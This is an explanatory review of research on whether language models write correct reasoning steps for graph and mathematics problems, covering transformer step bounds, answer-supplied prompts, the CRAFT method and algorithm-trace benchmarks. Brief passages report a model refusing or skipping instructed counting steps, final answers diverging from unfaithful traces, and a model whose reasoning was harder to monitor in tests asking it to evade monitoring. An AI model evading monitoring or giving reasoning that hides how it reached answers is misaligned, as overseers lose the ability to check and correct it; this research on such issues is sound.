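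The argument also doesn't cover explanations that nobody checks strictly. For example, "Nodes 0 and 4 are connected because both lie in a well-linked part of the graph" doesn't prove that the nodes are connected. If a grader accepts any plausible text, an explanation is easy to write, and one for a wrong answer may pass as easily as one for the right answer.

The biggest gap in the argument is that it only compares justifying an answer with finding it, and these answers are easy to find. A short program can find a witness for connectivity, cycles or shortest paths on any NLGraph graph in a fraction of a second, so justifying an answer takes little computation too. The argument therefore explains why a supplied answer shouldn't help much, but not why a strong language model would struggle with the task. Two possible reasons are that errors accumulate over many steps and that the model may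 have to write a lot of steps.

### How many written steps a transformer needs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It then adds the token to the input for the next pass, so by writing out steps it can do a longer computation than one pass through its layers allows.

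Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve it on graphs of every size without written steps. Writing a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length isn't enough either. Both proofs assume standard but unproven conjectures about computational complexity.

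Extra layers can take the place of written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 18 + 2 log₂ n layers are enough for a graph of n nodes, with the logarithm rounded up. Their construction starts with pairs of nodes joined by one edge and combines them to find pairs joined by at most two edges, then at most four, and so on. Two rounds would connect 0 to 4 in the example. Thirty layers would be enough for NLGraph's largest graphs, and 32, the depth of some small open models, would be enough for 128 nodes. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, about 43,000 for 35 nodes, so ordinary models are unlikely to do exactly this.

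This method outputs a yes or no without giving a path. In each round it tests every possible middle node between two others, but it passes on only whether one of them worked, not which one. A model that worked anything like this could answer connectivity questions correctly without ever constructing a path that it could write down as its reasoning. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) describes another way to reach the answer without readable steps, in which a transformer solves reachability efficiently by passing internal vectors instead of words from step to step.

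*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture. It applies to idealised transformers in which each attention head, a component that fetches information from earlier text, reads from a single position. For a graph with |E| edges and |V| nodes, the number of written steps in the worst case must be at least proportional to |E| log |V|, which is roughly the length of the edge list in binary. A written-out breadth-first search, which explores nodes in order of their distance from the start, achieves this bound.

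Their proof encodes a parity problem as a graph. Parity asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, so changing any one digit changes the answer. One can picture an "even" row and an "odd" row of nodes, where each digit determines whether the edges stay in their row or cross to the other. Whether a path leads from the start to the end of the even row then depends on every digit. If the transformer writes too few steps, some of the digits can be set so that everything it writes, including its answer, is the same whatever the remaining digits are. That answer must be wrong for some values of the remaining digits.

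Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers on random graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. The models had perfect accuracy with written steps of the length the theory calls for, but without written steps they did no better than guessing except on very small graphs.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) derive a similar bound from a different simplification, which limits how much information can pass from earlier to later text each time the model writes a token. Under that limit, the number of tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the number of edges. They also tested GPT-5.2 on 500 reachability problems at each of six sizes, up to 101 nodes. Accuracy fell to chance as the graphs grew when reasoning was turned off, but it was nearly perfect with reasoning on, and the number of tokens then rose roughly in line with graph size.

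In another test, Tomlinson and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning and asked for visible steps of a fixed length. Accuracy recovered only partly with limits of 50 and 100 words, but was nearly perfect with 200, even on graphs with 101 nodes. Those graphs had up to 303 edges, too many to go through one by one in 200 words, so they were probably much easier than the worst case.

These bounds count the steps needed to reach an answer, and they don't directly apply when the answer is supplied. The guessing argument would need a check that takes far fewer steps than the bound. But checking that no edge leaves a set means going through every edge, which can take about as many steps as the bound requires. When the supplied answer is "yes", the path may be far shorter than the edge list, but the model saves steps only if it can find the path without writing out the search. A model that explains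 a known answer in one line has to do that search within its layers.

Transformers can write out correct searches. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, construct transformers of at most two layers that write out Dijkstra's algorithm and depth-first search. Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise backs up. In the example, a search for node 5 from node 0 would write 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and stop. The visited nodes are exactly the set that proves there is no path, so these nine entries supply both the answer and its witness.

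A transformer can also learn to do this. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that training on carefully chosen examples can teach a two-layer transformer to perform depth-first search on graphs that were not in its training data. The proof does not cover large models trained on mixed text.

A large model may not follow such a procedure even when told to. In Tomlinson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 wrote out a graph search when asked to think step by step about reachability. But when they turned off its built-in reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one at a time, it often refused, or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total.

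## Four 2026 models tested with and without the correct answer

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, first posted in April 2026 and revised in October, compares the reasoning steps that models write with and without the correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues did not make this comparison for GPT-4. The paper tests four newer models: o4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The comparison is a pilot study for a method of repairing faulty reasoning. If models write false steps because they are unsure of the answer, telling them the answer should improve the steps.

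Both prompts contain a school mathematics problem and a request for a numbered solution with one calculation or deduction per step. One prompt also states the correct answer as a fact, without instructions on how to use it. The pilot then measures how well a model finds faulty steps in someone else's solution and how its own steps score on a set of automatic formulas.

### Finding faulty steps in someone else's solution

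The solutions to be checked come from a mathematics benchmark. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, and an average solution has 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them faulty. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved over 92% of the changes, so some of the labels are probably wrong. The errors fall into three groups:

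- Simplicity covers steps that are redundant or go round in a circle.
- Soundness covers steps that are false, contradict other steps or apply a rule where it doesn't hold.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and small alterations that still look right. This group also includes some fully correct solutions, to see whether a model objects to them.

The redundant steps in a solution can all be true. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* prints a model's solution to the problem of finding the largest two-digit number N such that N, 4N and 5N all become prime when their digits are reversed. The first few steps are enough to rule out every number above 79, but the model still tries 19 of those numbers one by one before it reaches 79, the correct answer.

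The pilot uses 200 problems from each group. The model scores every step for validity and redundancy, and the prompt includes a short example in which a solution calculates 15% of 80 as 120. A model given the correct answer, 12, can detect that the solution is wrong. The answer helps much less with detecting redundancy, because a solution with redundant steps can still end correctly.

Testing four models on three groups gave 12 comparisons, 11 of which showed no significant difference between the two prompts. The one significant difference was negligible in size, a drop in GPT-5.4-nano's score on the simplicity group from 0.77 without the answer to 0.72 with it.

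That fall is harder to interpret than it looks. The score is an F1, which combines precision (here, the share of approved steps that are correct) and recall (the share of correct steps that the model approves):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most steps in the benchmark are correct, so this version of F1 favors lenient models. On an average solution, a model that approved every step would catch no errors but still have a precision of 84% (11.3/13.4), a recall of 100%, and an F1 of about 0.91. GPT-5.4-nano became stricter when it had the answer. It rejected more correct steps, which lowered its F1, but it also caught more of the faulty ones.

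An earlier version of the study, which used Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in place of the two newer Gemini and DeepSeek models, gives a fuller breakdown. Each cell shows the result over all three groups without the answer and then with it:

| Model | Correct steps approved | Faulty steps caught | F1 for correct steps | F1 for faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% → 81% | 59% → 59% | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.45 → 0.47 |
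| GPT-5.4-nano | 65% → 61% | 55% → 65% | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.35 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78% → 79% | 62% → 65% | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% → 77% | 62% → 62% | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.43 → 0.45 |

The last column measures how well the models find faulty steps, which is how Song and colleagues score error detection. This measure is useful because two of the models they tested approved about 95% of correct steps and caught only 17% of faulty ones on average. By this measure, all four models in the table did slightly better with the answer. Gains of 0.02 or 0.03 could be noise, but since all four models improved, it is more natural to conclude that the answer had a small benefit, if any, than that it had none.

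### Scoring a model's own steps

A model that is good at finding errors in others' work may still write bad solutions itself. The pilot scored the models' own steps on 125 problems from each of four datasets: CosmosQA (questions that require reading between the lines of a passage), DROP (reading questions that need counting or arithmetic), eSNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

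The scores come from a set of formulas that Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, designed for judging reasoning without human graders. Most of them compare sentences by similarity. A small model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each step h, the formula finds the most similar sentence s in the problem and computes

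step score = (1 + highest cosine between h and any s) / 2

and the average over all the steps is a score called Faithfulness. Suppose a solution has two steps whose best matches have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5. The steps score 0.95 and 0.75, and the solution scores 0.85. A step at right angles to everything in the problem would still get 0.5, so real scores sit close together near the top of the scale.

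This score measures how closely the steps stick to the text of the problem. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. A related score, Informativeness, measures this closeness and also whether the steps use each sentence in the problem. Another score averages a classifier's ratings of how grammatical each step is.

None of these three scores measures whether a step is true. In one logic problem from *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, a ship called TS Leda is Norwegian, and some ships that are quiet and good at sea have powerful steam turbine engines. The model had to decide whether TS Leda is not Norwegian. It inferred that TS Leda has such engines because it is quiet and good at sea, which doesn't follow from "some". The final answer was still right because a later step used the statement that the ship is Norwegian. The false inference would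 probably get a high Faithfulness score because it repeats the problem's wording almost exactly.

Golovneva and colleagues compared their formulas with the judgements of five expert annotators. On the four pilot datasets, the highest correlations across many formulas and types of error ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers describe most of the correlations as moderate. The graded solutions came from GPT-3-era models, whose mistakes were often cruder than those of a 2026 model.

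When the prompt included the correct answer, all four models scored higher on CosmosQA and lower on GSM8K. The CosmosQA gain makes sense if the passage only hints at the answer, because having the answer would help the model pick which sentences to build on. Its output would then be more similar to the passage, whether or not the reasoning improved.

The gain on CosmosQA may not be stable, though. In the earlier version of the study, the dataset with consistent gains was eSNLI, where Faithfulness rose by 0.02 to 0.06 for every model. On CosmosQA, it stayed the same for two models and fell by 0.02 for the other two. The two versions didn't test all the same models, but a real effect of the answer on CosmosQA should have appeared at least slightly in both.

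The fall on GSM8K fits a more specific pattern in the earlier results. GSM8K comes with reference solutions, and one formula scores the model's closest match to each reference step and takes the lowest score. A low value means that the model probably left something out. When the models were given the answer, this value fell for all four, from 0.69 to 0.65 for o4-mini, 0.70 to 0.65 for GPT-5.4-nano, 0.66 to 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini-3-Flash. A model that already has the answer may simply skip part of the calculation. The formula doesn't distinguish a skipped step from a different but valid route, so these results only hint that a supplied answer can make an explanation less complete.

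### Whether the flaws are structural

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* concludes that the problem is the structure of the reasoning, not the model's uncertainty about the answer. The pilot supports a weaker claim, that supplying the answer made no large difference on these two measures.

"No significant difference" can mean that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to show one. Suppose the difference between a model's two scores varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then 200 problems would give the average difference only to within about 0.04 either way, and the gains in the table above are smaller than that. To show that the effect is too small to matter, the experimenters would have to choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large.

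It is also unclear how much uncertainty the supplied answer removed. In the earlier version, GPT-5.4-nano got 93.0% of GSM8K problems right by majority vote over several attempts, and o4-mini got 95.6%. The models could therefore have worked out most of the supplied answers themselves. A better test would use only problems that a model gets wrong without the answer.

Even a convincing null result would not be evidence of a structural problem in particular. The study describes flaws within a single step and flaws in how the steps fit together, and knowing the answer might fail to prevent either kind, for quite different reasons. The 19 needless attempts above 79 are a flaw in how the steps fit together and could fairly be called structural. The inference about the ship's engines is an ordinary logical mistake, confined to one step until the next step builds on it.

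The pilot also does little to support or undermine the claim about GPT-4, because it has no graph problems, half of it tests checking rather than writing, and most of the models are small and cheap. A stronger model might make better use of an answer or need it less.

### Writing one solution from five attempts

The proposed remedy is CRAFT, a three-stage method in which a model solves the same problem five times and then writes a new solution from the steps that recur.

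The method finds terms common across the five attempts and scores each step by how many of them it contains. It then deletes steps that score more than one standard deviation below the average for that problem.

Next, the model lists which earlier steps or given facts each remaining step depends on, with a confidence between 0 and 1. This turns the attempts into a graph in which the nodes are steps and facts, and the edges are dependencies. Each edge gets a weight in every attempt that contains it:

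weight = 0.7 × confidence + 0.3 × word overlap

Word overlap is the number of distinct words the two steps share divided by the number of distinct words across both steps. An edge is kept only if its weights over the five attempts add up to at least 1.5. No single weight can exceed 1, so a dependency that appears in only one attempt is always dropped. A dependency with a weight of 0.7 each time must appear in at least three attempts.

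Finally, the model writes a new solution one step at a time, with each step after the ones it depends on. It has the surviving version of each step as a guide.

The prompt for this last stage also includes the answer that most of the five attempts reached. Some configurations present it as a suggestion that the model may reject. Others instruct the model to "Generate reasoning that rigorously leads to this conclusion." So the remedy also supplies an answer, which may be wrong, even though supplying the correct answer did not reliably help in the pilot.

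### How much CRAFT helps

The main results are final-answer accuracies on about 500 problems from each of four datasets, two of logic (FLD and ProofWriter) and two of competition mathematics (Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench). The table compares CRAFT with a single ordinary attempt and with the most accurate of the other methods tested. The p-value is the probability of a gap between CRAFT and that method at least as large as the one observed, if the two were equally accurate.

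| Model | Dataset | One attempt | Best other method | CRAFT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 77.0% | 78.6% | 83.0% | 0.031 |
| | ProofWriter | 84.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 0.117 |
| | Omni-MATH | 33.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 0.003 |
| | OlympiadBench | 44.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 0.005 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 87.5% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 0.568 |
| | ProofWriter | 61.0% | 68.6% | 86.6% | <0.001 |
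| | Omni-MATH | 45.1% | 55.1% | 59.3% | 0.133 |
| | OlympiadBench | 61.6% | 65.8% | 73.4% | <0.001 |

CRAFT beats the best alternative in seven of the eight settings, significantly in five. Its gains over a single attempt are often large, and its mathematics results are impressive for a method that involves no training.

It is less clear that agreement between attempts produces these gains. A version of CRAFT that starts from a single attempt, with no others to compare it with, keeps most of the improvement. In the earlier version of the study, skipping the final rewrite lowered GPT-5.4-nano's OlympiadBench score by 21 points, while removing the graph lowered it by 6. For o4-mini, the drops were 15 and 16 points. Some of the benefit may come simply from having the model carefully rewrite the solution from notes. The ProofWriter figures also include an extra pass in which the model tries to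 prove the conclusion from the given rules and corrects the solution if its proof attempt and the solution disagree. Gemini's mathematics figures include an extra call that settles split votes.

These figures also measure the accuracy of answers, although the method is supposed to fix steps. The evidence on steps is much weaker. In the earlier version, ROSCOE's grammar scores rose by 1.4% to 5.9% and its repetition scores fell by 1.2% to 2.8%, but neither change shows that more of the steps were true.

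In its second stage, the filter mainly removes steps for being uncommon rather than for being false. It deleted 35% to 70% of the remaining steps, depending on the model and dataset, and the recorded reason for 94% to 99% of these deletions was that too few attempts shared the dependency. On the mathematics problems, a separate check for false arithmetic accounted for 53 of the roughly 47,000 steps flagged. The true number may be higher, because a step that failed several checks was counted only under the first. Many of the discarded steps were presumably correct but unusual.

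The experimenters worry more about the opposite error. They list as a limitation of the method that many attempts at a hard problem may share the same wrong reasoning. All five attempts come from one model, so they are likely to go wrong in similar ways. In the six-node graph, for example, a model might tend to misread the weight of the edge between nodes 2 and 3 as 7. Suppose the filter keeps a step if it appears in at least three of five attempts, and each attempt makes this mistake independently. If each attempt has a 20% chance of making the mistake, the filter keeps the false step about 6% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the filter keeps it about 68% of the time, so a common mistake becomes more likely to appear than it was in a single attempt. Comparing the step with the list of edges would catch the mistake in either case.

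## Tracing graph algorithms step by step

A program can check a model's steps most thoroughly when the prompt specifies what each step must contain. For a graph problem, the prompt can specify an algorithm and require the algorithm's state, meaning everything it keeps in memory, after every step. For breadth-first search, the state is the queue of nodes to process and the set of nodes already visited. For Dijkstra's algorithm, it is the visited set and the shortest distance found so far to each node. The model's output is then a trace, a series of steps written in a fixed format, and a program can run the same algorithm and compare the states at each step.

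The experiments below measure how often a model writes correct steps when writing the steps is the whole task. None of them puts the answer in the prompt.

### Three steps of Dijkstra's algorithm

Here are the states after the first three steps of the run from node 0 on the six-node graph. The algorithm always moves to the nearest unvisited node, and ∞ marks a node it hasn't reached yet:

| Step | Node visited | Updates | Distances to nodes 0 to 5 |
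|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Node 1 gets 0 + 4 = 4, node 2 gets 0 + 1 = 1 | 0, 4, 1, ∞, ∞, ∞ |
| 2 | 2 | Node 1 drops to 1 + 2 = 3, node 3 gets 1 + 8 = 9 | 0, 3, 1, 9, ∞, ∞ |
| 3 | 1 | Node 3 drops to 3 + 5 = 8 | 0, 3, 1, 8, ∞, ∞ |

Two more steps visit node 3, which gives node 4 its distance of 11, and then node 4, which changes nothing.

Suppose a model adds 1 + 8 wrongly in step 2 and writes 10 for node 3. In step 3 it finds the route of length 8 and replaces the 10, just as it would have replaced the correct value of 9. Every later state is correct, and the run ends with the correct answer, 11. Final-answer accuracy counts this run as correct, while a program that checks the trace finds one wrong state out of five.

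If the model instead forgets, in the same step, to lower node 1's distance from 4 to 3, step 3 gives 4 + 5 = 9 for node 3, which is no improvement, and the run ends on 12. Four of the five states are then wrong, although the model made only one mistake and applied the rules correctly afterwards. A count of wrong states can therefore exaggerate the number of mistakes, so it helps to know which step went wrong first.

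Supplying the answer would help little with either slip. It wouldn't expose the first, because that trace ends on the correct length, 11, anyway. With the second, the trace would end on 12, which would reveal an error but not its location. The model could change 12 to 11 in the last lines, but that would only add more false steps. The full trace contains 30 distances (five states of six nodes), and the supplied answer determines two of them.

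### Matching every state

Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues, in *GraphStateEval*, ran this kind of test on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model had to run breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm on graphs of 3 to 12 nodes, writing the complete state at every pass through the algorithm's loop. The prompts included no worked examples, and nobody corrected the model's states along the way. Some prompts described the algorithm in ordinary language, and some gave its source code.

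The shape of the graph mattered as much as its size. When the nodes formed a single line, the traces stayed nearly perfect up to 12 nodes, probably because such a graph offers few choices at each step. The traces got much worse beyond about six nodes on random graphs with few edges, but often stayed accurate up to about ten on random graphs with many edges and on graphs in which every pair of nodes shares an edge. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the better results on these denser graphs to shallower searches, since most nodes are only an edge or two from the start.

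For all three algorithms, the model's final answers were right more often than its intermediate states. Kapoor and colleagues call this "algorithmic reward hacking", which is a strange name because reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a training signal or a score. Ordinary arithmetic errors can produce the same gap, for example when the model writes an incorrect 10 and later replaces it with the correct 8.

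The gap could also arise because the model finds the answer without using its trace, which may often be possible on graphs this small. In the example, the run with the wrong 10 still leads to 11, so the model may well have used its trace to get the answer. But if a model forgot to lower node 1's distance, wrote a trace that leads to 12 and then answered 11, the answer must have come from somewhere else, and the trace would be unfaithful as well as incorrect. One way to tell these cases apart is to run the algorithm one step forward from each state the model wrote and check whether the result matches the next state. Comparing the states with a single true run, and the answer with a single true answer, can't distinguish them.

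The experiment used one mid-sized model and one seed (the number that fixes its random choices), so it is hard to say how much the results would change with a different seed. Kapoor and colleagues call the results exploratory.

### From single steps to whole runs

Scoring each step goes back at least to MAGMA (Taylor et al., 2024), a benchmark that covers the three algorithms above and two others on graphs of 5 to 50 nodes. Taylor and colleagues tested GPT-4o and several models with seven or eight billion parameters, and scored the final step separately from the earlier ones. GPT-4o did considerably better when prompts led it through the intermediate steps than when they asked only for the result. Weaker models more often left out a node or edge than invented one.

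MAGMA always supplies the correct earlier steps, so a mistake in step 2 can't carry over into step 3. The score therefore measures how well a model continues a correct trace, not whether it could write the whole trace itself. Even the benchmark's "trajectory accuracy" is an average over steps, so it doesn't give the share of runs without a mistake.

*Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) measured both things on the same models. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on each of six algorithms, using 900 random graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, and tested them on 150 new ones. At each step, the model read the graph and the current state and wrote only the next action, such as which node to visit and which distances to change. A program then applied the action and wrote out the new state, which spared the model much of the copying that Gemma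 had to do.

Step accuracy here is the share of actions that were correct when the preceding state was correct. For the whole-run score, the model started from the beginning and continued from whatever state its own actions produced. A run counts as exact if its final result matches the reference, which for Dijkstra's algorithm means the right distance for every node. A run can still count if a later step repairs a mistake, so this score is a strict form of final-answer accuracy.

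The table gives both scores as percentages. The figure between them is the share of exact runs expected if errors occurred independently at each step. Colouring means giving every node a colour that none of its neighbours has. Borůvka's and Prim's algorithms both find a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes with the lowest total weight.

| Algorithm | Llama: steps | Expected runs | Exact runs | Qwen: steps | Expected runs | Exact runs |
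|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 97 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 46 | 95.3 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8 | 96 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 46 | 94.0 |
| Colouring | 98.8 | 73 | 80.0 | 99.2 | 82 | 86.0 |
| Borůvka | 92.7 | 16 | 21.3 | 92.9 | 17 | 25.3 |
| Dijkstra | 83.5 | 1 | 13.3 | 86.7 | 3 | 17.3 |
| Prim | 93.9 | 21 | 41.3 | 87.7 | 4 | 14.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the two models completed no exact runs in 1,800 attempts, and asking them to reason in writing first made no difference. After fine-tuning, they became reliable at both kinds of search but still struggled with Dijkstra's algorithm. They got 84% to 87% of its steps right, but got every step right in only 13% to 17% of runs.

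### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and an error in one step makes an error in another no more or less likely, then it gets n steps in a row right with probability

pⁿ

If a model has an 85% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will get all 11 steps right in about 17% of runs. To get 90% of 25-step runs entirely right, it would need to be right 99.6% of the time at each step, and for 100 steps it would need 99.9%. This is one reason a strong model might still fail to write a long justification of an answer it already has, since knowing the answer helps with the intermediate steps only if it makes each of them more reliable.

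The formula is only an approximation, though, and a poor one for Dijkstra's algorithm. The runs averaged about 25 steps, not 11, so if errors were independent, only 1% to 3% of the runs would have been exact. The models did about as well as the formula predicts for runs of half that length.

One explanation is that errors cluster in particular graphs. The clearest case is Qwen's breadth-first search, which averaged 0.77 wrong actions per graph, or about 115 over the whole test, yet failed in only seven of the 150 runs. If the errors had been spread evenly, more than half the runs would have failed. Most of the errors must therefore have been in a few graphs that were very hard for the model, as Podstawski also points out.

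Dijkstra's algorithm can also repair some errors, as it repaired the 10 in the example. It never raises a distance, so it can correct an overestimate when it finds a shorter route, but it can't correct an underestimate. If the model had written 1 + 8 = 7, node 3 would have kept the 7 and the run would have ended on 10.

The chance of an error also changes during a run. Among failed runs, the first wrong action came at about step 4 for Dijkstra's algorithm and about step 20 for Borůvka's. By itself, this variation would make exact runs rarer than the formula predicts, so the other two effects must more than offset it.

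Podstawski warns that the gap between success rates on single steps and whole runs doesn't prove that models do worse after a mistake. Whole runs would succeed less often than single steps even if a mistake left the later steps just as easy. Models may still do worse after a mistake, since their own mistakes lead to states that their training examples never contained.

### Whether exact matching is too strict

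Scoring steps by exact match can mark correct steps wrong, because many algorithms leave some choices open. A breadth-first search from node 0 of the example graph may put nodes 1 and 2 in the queue in either order, and both are correct. Taylor and colleagues defend exact matching by arguing that an algorithm's steps have no equivalent alternatives, which is true only after someone has fixed a rule for breaking ties.

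Podstawski and Kapoor et al. both fix such a rule. This seems fair for fine-tuned models, because all their training examples follow it. A model that was not fine-tuned, like Gemma, can follow the rule only if the prompt contains it or the model happens to use the same rule as the programmer.

Ties may well have affected the figures for Dijkstra's algorithm. The weights in Podstawski's graphs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so two unvisited nodes must often have been equally near the source. A model that visited the "wrong" one lost credit for that step, but the final distances would be the same. The true share of valid steps is therefore probably higher than 84% to 87%, which would also help explain why so many runs succeeded.

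Ties are much less likely to explain the low share of exact runs, since the shortest distances don't depend on the order of visits. Podstawski also applied a looser check, which accepted any complete set of distances that no edge violates. Over both models' 300 runs, it accepted one more run than exact matching did. The objection is stronger for spanning trees, because a graph with repeated weights can have several minimum spanning trees and the score accepts only one of them.

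A better solution is to write a checker that accepts every valid result. Xu, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphOmni*, did this for breadth-first search, asking models for the order in which the search reaches the nodes and accepting any order that a correct search could produce. OpenAI's o4-mini still deteriorated quickly:

| Nodes | Valid search order | Connectivity | Cycle detection |
|---|---|---|---|
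| 5–10 | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 10–20 | 79% | 99% | 98% |
| 20–30 | 32% | 92% | 96% |

Strict marking can't explain the fall to 32%. On graphs of the same size, the model was right 92% of the time about whether two nodes are connected (guessing would score about 66%) and 96% of the time about cycles. Claude 3.5 shows the same contrast on the largest graphs, scoring 97% on connectivity and 27% on search order. The comparison is a little unfair, because a search order has to include every node the search reaches, in the right place, while a connectivity question may need only a short path. Even so, the models usually answered the yes-or-no questions correctly on graphs where they usually failed to write out the full search.

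### Mistakes in carrying out the right method

A model could write false steps because it hasn't learned the algorithm or because it has learned the algorithm but makes mistakes carrying it out. For larger models, most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea et al., 2026) tested five models on textbook problems, including 21 about graph algorithms and structures. GPT-5 got 57% of those 21 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 38%. GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers into categories, and it put eight of GPT-5's nine and 11 of Claude's 13 under "correct algorithm, wrong execution". That category is broad, covering any computational or logical error in applying a suitable method. GPT-4o's verdicts on which answers were right agreed reasonably well with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

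Nader and colleagues also repeated every failed problem three times. Across the five models, 50 of the 71 failures recurred in all three repeats, which is more evidence that the errors are not independent. A model that fails on a problem tends to fail on it again, so asking for another trace may not help much.

GrAlgoBench, from Zhang and colleagues, has nine tasks on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes taken from real networks such as flight routes and Wikipedia links. They used o3-mini to label the errors in long written solutions, and three postgraduates checked a sample. Qwen3-32B made errors in carrying out an algorithm at rates of 35% and 49% on two groups of tasks, but chose the wrong algorithm at a rate of only about 6%. The most common of these execution errors were failing to update the state correctly and leaving something out, like the missing update to node 1 in the example. The model also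 made errors in recalling the graph itself, at a rate above 21% in both groups.

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini for the total weight of a minimum spanning tree on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes. When the models worked in words, none of them solved any of the problems, even with several attempts at each. When they could write and run a program, they solved 88%, 92% and 100% of the problems. The models could evidently write out a method for finding the tree but couldn't carry out its steps in words.

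Longer inputs also make tracing harder. Zhang and colleagues took graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names. DeepSeek-R1 had to find the heaviest triangle, three nodes that all share edges. Its accuracy was 100% when the problem took up 4,000 tokens and 22% when it took up 64,000. An algorithm would need the same steps in both cases, so p in the formula above must depend heavily on how much text the model has to look through at each step.

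Models that reason at length often check their own work, which could in principle keep errors from accumulating. Zhang and colleagues found that on most tasks fewer than 30% of these checks caught an earlier error, and concluded that self-checking is largely ineffective. That conclusion may be too harsh, because a check on a correct step counts as a failure even though there is no error to find.

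Both studies sorted only the solutions with wrong final answers. That is sensible for finding out why models fail, but it leaves out the cases that matter most here. A solution that included the step 1 + 8 = 10 but still gave the correct final distance of 11 would not have gone to the judge.

### The strongest models of 2026

Most of these experiments use models that are small or at least a year old. For the strongest models of 2026, the best-known graph test is GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025 to measure how well models use very long prompts. The prompt lists the edges of a huge directed graph whose nodes are named with random codes. The model must either run a breadth-first search and list the nodes at a given distance from the start, or list a node's parents (the nodes with an edge leading to it).

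In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic published these scores for prompts of up to 256,000 and up to a million tokens:

| Task | Prompt length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| | 1 million | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents | 256,000 | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| | 1 million | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

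The figures are average F1 scores, computed over the nodes in each answer, so a score of 91.1 doesn't mean that 91.1% of the answers were entirely right. The GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI. Anthropic reworded the search question to remove an ambiguity and changed how empty answers were scored, so the comparison between the two companies' models is rough.

Mythos 5 does remarkably well compared with Gemma, which had trouble with seven nodes. At the shorter length, it is almost perfect at finding a node's parents, which takes a single search through the list of edges. Its score is nearly nine points lower on breadth-first search, which needs many such lookups, each building on the last. This is consistent with a model that reads the graph well but makes mistakes somewhere in a long procedure.

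GraphWalks scores only the final set of nodes, so its results only hint at whether a model's steps are correct. A model could visit nodes in an impossible order or list a false edge and still get full marks if the final set is correct. Nobody seems to have published a check of these models' steps on GraphWalks or any similar graph task. *Trace as State* (2026) comes closest. It puts written reasoning from first attempts at GraphWalks problems back into the prompt as hints, warns that they "may contain mistakes", and tells the model to verify them against the graph, but the model still has to answer in a single line.

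Newer models may not have a GraphWalks score. The long-context section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains only ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software. The long-context table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from the same month, lists only MRCR, another long-prompt test, with scores of 96% and 100%.

Checking the steps may also be getting harder. In tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. An experimenter could still ask such a model for every state of Dijkstra's algorithm and check each one with a program. That would show whether the model can write a correct trace, but the model may not have needed the trace to find the answer.

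## Maze-solving models whose search steps can be checked by program

Bhambri and colleagues compared correct and incorrect training steps on questions about short texts. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with mazes. They trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew every example the models had learned from. Each model wrote out a search of a maze and then a route through it, and a program could check both.

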